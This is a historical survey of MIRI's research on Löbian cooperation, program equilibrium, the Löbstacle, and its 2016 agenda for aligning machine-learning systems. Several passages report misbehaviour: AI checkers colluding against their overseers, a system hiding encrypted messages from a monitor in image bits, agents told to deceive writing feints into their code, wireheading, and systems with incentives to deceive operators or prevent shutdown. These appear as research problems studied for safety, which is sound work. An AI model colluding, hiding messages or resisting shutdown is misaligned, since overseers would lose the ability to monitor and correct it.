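> If PA proves, for all k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

The theorem assumes a proof system that allows abbreviations and can write a number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does. If a statement has a proof of k characters, the system must also be able to prove, in some bounded number of characters, that this proof exists, and f has to grow fast enough to allow for the length of the second proof. Critch estimates that in practical theorem provers this length would be at most proportional to k, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

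Let p(k) be the statement that FairBotₖ, which searches proofs of up to k characters, cooperates with itself. If p(k) has a proof within the limit, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The theorem then implies that FairBotₖ cooperates with itself for all large enough k. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether it would, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. Most people expect both copies to keep searching until they hit the limit.

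Critch also proves a version for two different programs. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and its limit on proof length must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If the basic limits are high enough, the two programs cooperate. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), presents both theorems.

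This removes the need for infinite searches, but it doesn't make the searches practical. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't show that it is low, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

Critch also uses the result to answer the old objection that one player's choice does not cause the other's. He argues that even if two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither could have gained by printing D, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

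### Partial knowledge and changing populations

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet". They considered the perfectly reliable exchange of source code their most artificial assumption. They thought governments and corporations might resemble modal agents more than individual people do, but that applying the theorems even to them would not be straightforward.

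Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A belief that always identifies the right program gives the usual source-code game, and one that is the same for every opponent gives the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged under replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which higher-scoring programs become more common. The researchers warn that if developers use AI systems to check one another, "cooperation" between those systems could mean colluding against the people in charge.

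A reader of LaVictoire's 2013 announcement of the preprint had raised a different worry about populations. If everybody submits FairBot and a few programs mutate into CooperateBot, the mutants earn 2 points per match, just as the FairBots do, so they can spread by chance. Once they make up more than half of the population, a rare DefectBot earns more than 2 on average, because it gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot. DefectBots then multiply, and the population may end in mutual defection.

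PrudentBots slow this process by exploiting CooperateBots, but they cooperate with FairBots just as they do with each other. A population of PrudentBots can therefore drift towards FairBot first and then decline in the same way. CliqueBots resist this drift better because they punish any mutant immediately. Duclaux and colleagues found that replicator dynamics can select cooperative equilibria, but standard replicator dynamics has no random mutation, so their result doesn't address the worry about drift.

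FairBot and a modified PrudentBot can cooperate with a program that uses simulation instead of proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations almost certainly ends, because each step has some chance of stopping it. It ends in cooperation, which both programs then copy. Oesterheld proved that this program and the proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other. The original PrudentBot defects because the simulating program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, but a version that requires only a high enough probability of defection against DefectBot cooperates.

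Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical than proof. They also found that simulation-based programs can sustain the full range of program equilibria only with a shared source of randomness. LaVictoire's bargaining agents also relied on shared randomness to make deals that average two outcomes.

### Beyond one game

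Alex Mennen (2017), in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, asked whether modal agents were a "one-act pony". In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A modal agent's choice eventually stops changing along the chain of worlds, so a player can design an opponent that waits until then and beats it. Against any random mixture of modal agents, the other player can find a modal agent that wins almost every time, so the game has no equilibrium.

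Letting the agents themselves randomise restores an equilibrium, but some problems remain. When three pirates divide ten coins by majority agreement, any two can do better by cutting out the third. Mennen also found a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which no equilibrium between agents of bounded rank gives the players the best joint result. One respondent agreed that such problems made modal agents less promising to study than newer methods based on probability.

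*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an online post about learning in repeated games, objects that people have crafted modal agents for specific games, whereas a general reasoner would cooperate because of how it reasons about everything. The post proposes an agent that starts with a set of hypotheses about the other players, acts on the one with the highest predicted payoff, and moves to another when events refute it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents begin by defecting in the hope of exploiting each other, then lower their demands until these are compatible. The post conjectures that two players will usually settle near an outcome that neither could improve without harming the other, but argues for this only informally. Its agents also need many rounds to learn, whereas FairBot cooperates in a single round.

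### Language models that read code

Language models can read code without searching for proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as "approximate interpreters" of other agents' programs, to make program equilibrium practical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how accurately models read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a Python library and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

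The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84.2% of the time when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Mistral Small was right only 40.2% of the time on the original code, but 79.7% when prompted to reason step by step. Newer models may well do better, but an agent that cooperates when it only probably understands its opponent can be exploited, so it loses FairBot's guarantee.

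Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages, and at each stage the programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

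Over ten runs, the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. Only the deceptive agents wrote feints into their code. The cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures and were the main users of direct imitation. Unlike FairBot, these agents met the same opponent repeatedly and could retaliate, which can sustain cooperation even between players who never see each other's code.

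## The Löb primer, MIRIx, the forum and the turn to machine learning

Löb's theorem appeared in MIRI's papers on other topics besides modal agents. LaVictoire gave an introductory talk on its many uses at a MIRIx workshop, a type of independently organised event that MIRI funded, and expanded the notes into *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. MIRI released this primer on 18 March 2015, the day it opened its research forum to the public.

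In the introduction, reprinted in MIRI's *New report*, LaVictoire explains why so much of the institute's work cites Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. His short answer is that the theorem shows the simplest form of the self-reference that arises when a program has to reason about a world that includes its own output. The primer is for people who can follow a proof and write a program but have never studied logic.

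### An agent that cannot vouch for its successor

The primer opens with Deep Thought 1.0 (DT1), an imaginary AI that takes an action only if it can show that the consequences will be good on balance. One possible action is to build Deep Thought 2.0 (DT2), which is better at deduction. DT1 can't work out in advance everything DT2 will do, because DT2 will prove things that DT1 cannot. It seems enough for DT1 to know that DT2 has the same goals, acts only when it deduces that the result will be good, and makes reliable deductions, but DT1 cannot establish the last of these.

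Suppose DT1 proves statements in a formal system S, and DT2 in a stronger system T that contains S.

1. To rely on DT2's deductions, DT1 must prove in S, for every statement φ, "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. T contains S, so S also proves "if S proves φ, then T proves φ".
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give a proof in S of "if S proves φ, then φ".
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves φ.

Here φ can be any statement, including 2+2=5. DT1 can therefore vouch for DT2 only if S is inconsistent, and then T is inconsistent too. The argument also works if S and T are the same system, so DT1 can't vouch for an exact copy of itself either. People at MIRI nicknamed the problem the "Löbstacle".

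When LaVictoire posted the primer on LessWrong, a reader asked whether the problem affects Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It does, according to a MIRI paper quoted in reply. Before the machine makes even a slight change to its proof searcher, it has to show that whatever the new searcher proves is true, because the new version will make further rewrites whenever that searcher proves them useful.

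Another reader suggested that DT1 need only prove that DT2 is reliable *if DT1 is*. One reply was that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a formal system that assumes its own consistency is inconsistent. But the suggestion could also mean, more modestly, that DT1 keeps its old axioms and acts when it can prove "if I am consistent, this action is good". That rule avoids the contradiction, though it still doesn't let DT1 approve a successor that reasons in a stronger system.

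Someone else proposed leaving the problem to the AI, which would be better at it than people. But an AI of roughly human ability might find a makeshift solution that changes its successor's values. If the successor were clever enough to solve the problem properly, it would preserve the wrong values from then on.

A self-described layman asked why this work had to be done in pure logic, since many problems that are intractable in general have numerical methods that work in particular cases. LaVictoire replied that deterministic objects in formal systems are easier to prove things about, and compared the approach to searching under the streetlight before going out into the dark. He hoped that much of what researchers found this way would still hold once randomness and limited computing power were added. His example was Löbian cooperation with bounded proof searches, which Critch proved the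 following year.

A harder objection was that nothing in AI or cognitive science suggests that intelligent agents work by deduction, so the obstacle might exist only in the model. The streetlight reply doesn't really answer this, and MIRI later made most of its progress on self-trust with probabilistic methods.

The primer also covers "spurious counterfactuals", where an agent makes a bad choice because of Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", and takes the $5 if it finds one. If the statement is provable, the agent takes the $5, which makes both halves true. The second half is true because, in logic, a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true. PA can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement, and the agent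 takes the $5.

To avoid such traps, an agent needs a sound account of what would happen if it did something that it provably won't do. MIRI concluded in 2015 that the lack of such an account was a serious weakness of proof-based decision theory. Scott Garrabrant, who joined the staff that December, conjectured that the lengths of proofs could help provide one, but Sam Eisenstat refuted both the conjecture and a revised version. LaVictoire was one of five people with unpublished results on the question that year.

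### MIRIx

MIRIx began outside MIRI, when Garrabrant and a few others wanted to hold events like MIRI's official workshops. They at first called them something like "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI asked them to drop the name because it implied that MIRI was in charge, and suggested "MIRIx" by analogy with TEDx, the independently run local versions of TED's events.

MIRI reimbursed the organisers' expenses. A workshop could be a few friends reading papers and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. A MIRI research fellow could sometimes join a group's first meeting, in person or by video, to give tutorials and answer questions. MIRI said it paid for the workshops because it wanted more people thinking about AI safety, more researchers to invite to its main workshops, and more candidates to hire. Garrabrant organised independent workshops, then went to a MIRI summer event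 and later received a job offer.

MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. Its web page eventually listed 15 groups, in places as far apart as Kagoshima, Canberra, Tel Aviv and Zagreb. The contact for the Los Angeles group was Alex Mennen, who showed that modal agents have no equilibrium in matching pennies. LaVictoire's documented part in the programme was giving the talk that became the primer. MIRI had discontinued MIRIx by 2024.

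### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

Much of the early work on modal agents had appeared on LessWrong. LaVictoire said that academics sent there to read about decision theory wondered why the same site had discussions of polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Other work had circulated in a closed email group, which outsiders could neither find nor join. The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was meant to be narrower than LessWrong and more open than the email group. Fallenstein, Alice Monday and Elliott Jin worked on its code.

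The forum had been running privately for several months before the launch, so it already had articles when it opened. MIRI highlighted eight of them, including Slepnev's on using modal fixed points to formalise causality between logical facts, Christiano's on stable self-improvement, and Fallenstein's on an implementation of modal updateless decision theory. MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts there in 2015.

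LaVictoire set out the forum's scope in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015). The general subject was how to make machines pursue what their developers intended, even if the machines can modify themselves and solve problems better than their developers can. The topics he listed were decision theory, corrigibility, learning human values, reasoning about mathematical facts that one has not yet worked out, and self-trust. On self-trust, he warned that one known way round the Löbian obstacle allows an agent to put off acting for ever.

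The first version of the post also listed off-topic subjects, including "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning" and anything that nobody could yet usefully model in mathematics. Several readers objected on LessWrong. Some thought the wording would drive away AI researchers who cared about safety. Others pointed out that a ban on whatever was not yet formalised would rule out discussing how to formalise it, and might encourage people to use mathematical notation to make weak ideas look stronger.

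The most persistent critic objected to MIRI's whole approach. The critic said that recommendation systems were already showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and that a system that respected its creators' values even in that small domain would be immediately useful and teach theorists something. The critic argued that practice and theory had nearly always advanced together in engineering, but MIRI was studying idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which real systems would not resemble. The critic expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within 10 to 15 years, and doubted that MIRI would have practical results by then.

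LaVictoire answered that the forum had to be about groundwork for safety methods that could withstand smarter-than-human AI, and that people could discuss the latest techniques in plenty of other places. Jessica Taylor, who was studying for a master's degree in AI while working for MIRI, conceded more. She said that a post on whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome, but not one on its performance on standard tasks. A small-scale demonstration of value learning, like the critic's recommendation system, would also be on topic.

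Taylor defended the idealised models. She argued that if nobody knew how to make an AI safe even with unlimited computing power, it was hard to say much about doing it with limited power. She cited Alan Turing, who worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The critic replied that Charles Babbage had designed such a machine about a century before Turing. Taylor thought AGI was fairly unlikely within 10 to 15 years, but agreed that partial solutions would be worth having by then in case it came.

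LaVictoire's reworded rule excluded "general advances" in AI and machine learning unless they were applied directly to the forum's subjects. It also replaced the ban on unformalised material with a ban on "non-technical philosophizing". The changes addressed the complaints about wording but left the forum's priorities unchanged.

The AI Alignment Forum later replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, a trial version was announced on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October. The founders wanted a place where established researchers could discuss current work and new ones could enter the field.

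### Goal stability in a learning system

One of the eight articles at the launch, *Proposal*, was about machine learning. In it, LaVictoire suggested that MIRI, which had so far concentrated on exact proofs about simple models, could also study some of its topics in working programs. The article focused on corrigibility. An agent that can reflect on its own goals will generally resist changes to them, even by its developers, and LaVictoire wanted to reproduce a small version of this resistance in an ordinary learning algorithm.

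The first stage is a procedure, F, that adjusts both a model and the criterion used to score it. If the criterion is a set of weights on different kinds of error, F might gradually reduce every weight to zero, after which any model gets a perfect score. This is a simple form of wireheading, in which a system raises its score by tampering with the measure. LaVictoire expected some criteria to collapse this way and others to remain stable.

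F only drifts, because it cannot predict the effects of changing the criterion. So LaVictoire added a second procedure, X, which takes random samples of the training data, runs F many times on each, and scores the resulting models by the *original* criterion. Because X keeps the best result, it can select changes of criterion that later lead to better models by the original one, which is a rudimentary kind of strategy. A final stage would add feedback from the developers, to find out which criteria let the system converge on what they wanted.

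One commenter, who had discussed the idea with LaVictoire, still couldn't see the connection to corrigibility. The commenter also noted that machine learning often does the reverse of F and looks for criteria that make the current model look bad. Boosting, for instance, gives more weight in the next round to examples the model gets wrong. Another reader pointed out that X returns a model and a criterion together, but nothing guarantees that retraining on that criterion would produce that model. LaVictoire had asked for collaborators with a machine-learning background and knew of at least one grant application based on the idea.

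### The 2016 agenda

Fourteen months after the argument over the forum's scope, MIRI made machine learning one of its two main subjects. Taylor announced in May 2016 that she, LaVictoire and Critch, half of the research team, would spend most of their time on it for at least the next year. MIRI (2016) asked what would happen if methods like those used in machine learning at the time succeeded in creating AGI. A commenter on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* described the agenda as a plan for a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which little time remains and AI systems are not much better understood than deep learning was then.

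The full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, followed in July 2016. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch set out eight problems. Yudkowsky and Christiano had supplied many of the initial ideas, and LaVictoire and Critch helped to develop them.

| Problem | What a solution would do |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training data do not settle a case, and ask a person |
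| Robust human imitation | Do a complex task as a trusted person would have done it |
| Informed oversight | Help a human supervisor to judge the system's actions accurately |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Put a sandwich in the room, instead of fooling the camera that checks for one |
| Conservative concepts | Make ordinary burritos from examples, not tiny ones that barely count |
| Impact measures | Build a house without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials |
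| Mild optimization | Stop once the goal is well enough achieved |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to deceive its operators or prevent its own shutdown |

For the first problem, Taylor and colleagues use an old parable about an army neural network that learned to tell Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise brightness. A better system would detect that its training pictures included no Soviet tank on a cloudy day and would ask about one.

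An existing method called KWIK learning ("knows what it knows") does something like this. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data, such as "tank type matters" and "brightness matters", and gives an answer only when they all agree. Otherwise it asks a person. Under certain conditions it asks only a limited number of times and never makes a serious mistake, and Taylor and colleagues were looking for a guarantee this strong. But the initial set of hypotheses has to include a correct one, and efficient versions existed only for simple sets.

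They argue that a supervisor who is cleverer than the system may still fail to catch it cheating. A program trained to write novels could plagiarise one and disguise the copying, which is easier than detecting it. In a purer example, system A draws pictures of cats and system B checks them for hidden messages to system C. A can encrypt a message so that only C can read it, then hide it in the least significant digits of the image. B can't distinguish the message from random noise, however intelligent B is. Christiano had suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the books a story draws on. Nobody knew what form the report should take when the supervisor can't anticipate how the system might cheat.

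The paper offers partial leads on these research questions but no result comparable to the theorem on FairBot. MIRI planned to split its time about equally between this agenda and the older one, which relied on fewer assumptions about when advanced AI would arrive or how it would work.

### Probability in place of provability

The older programme was also moving away from LaVictoire's methods. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that much of the institute's recent decision theory relied on probability and topological fixed points for problems its researchers had earlier approached through provability. A topological fixed point is a point that a continuous function maps to itself. Here it replaces the fixed points of provability logic that determine how two modal agents play.

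Two tools made the change possible. Reflective oracles let agents answer questions about equally powerful agents without paradox. Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and others developed in 2016, assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. After seeing enough digits of π, for example, a sensible reasoner should expect 3 and 8 to appear equally often, even without a proof. An agent that needs only a high probability that its successor reasons well does not have to prove the conditional to which Löb's theorem applies.

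MIRI said it made the shift because most of its progress on self-trust had come from these techniques. A commenter on the page *Löb's theorem* likewise recalled that the Löbstacle was a major concern at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016, and a much smaller one after the logical inductor.

The same update reported that senior staff expected AGI sooner than before. MIRI was starting new lines of research that it would keep private at least until late 2017, partly to avoid speeding up AGI by publishing something useful to people building it.

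### Departures

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that LaVictoire and Taylor had left, but gave no reason. It also announced the arrival of four full-time researchers, Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, and said that research priorities had shifted somewhat as a result of these changes.

According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI had reduced its work on the machine-learning agenda because it found those problems "less obviously tractable" than its other research, though still highly important. It had also spent less than planned that year, mainly because the researchers on that agenda had moved on to other projects, "on good terms". The review does not name them or explain whether MIRI lost interest before or after they left.

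Work on agent foundations continued without LaVictoire. In 2017 Garrabrant reorganised it around four problems, one of which was still decision theory. He and Demski later presented the four as parts of a single problem, "embedded agency", which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about.

In 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), one reader welcomed the change, agreeing that technical alignment research was very unlikely to succeed fast enough and concluding that AI development would have to slow down. That August, Abram Demski (2024), who had been out of a job for a little over a month, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of the new strategy.
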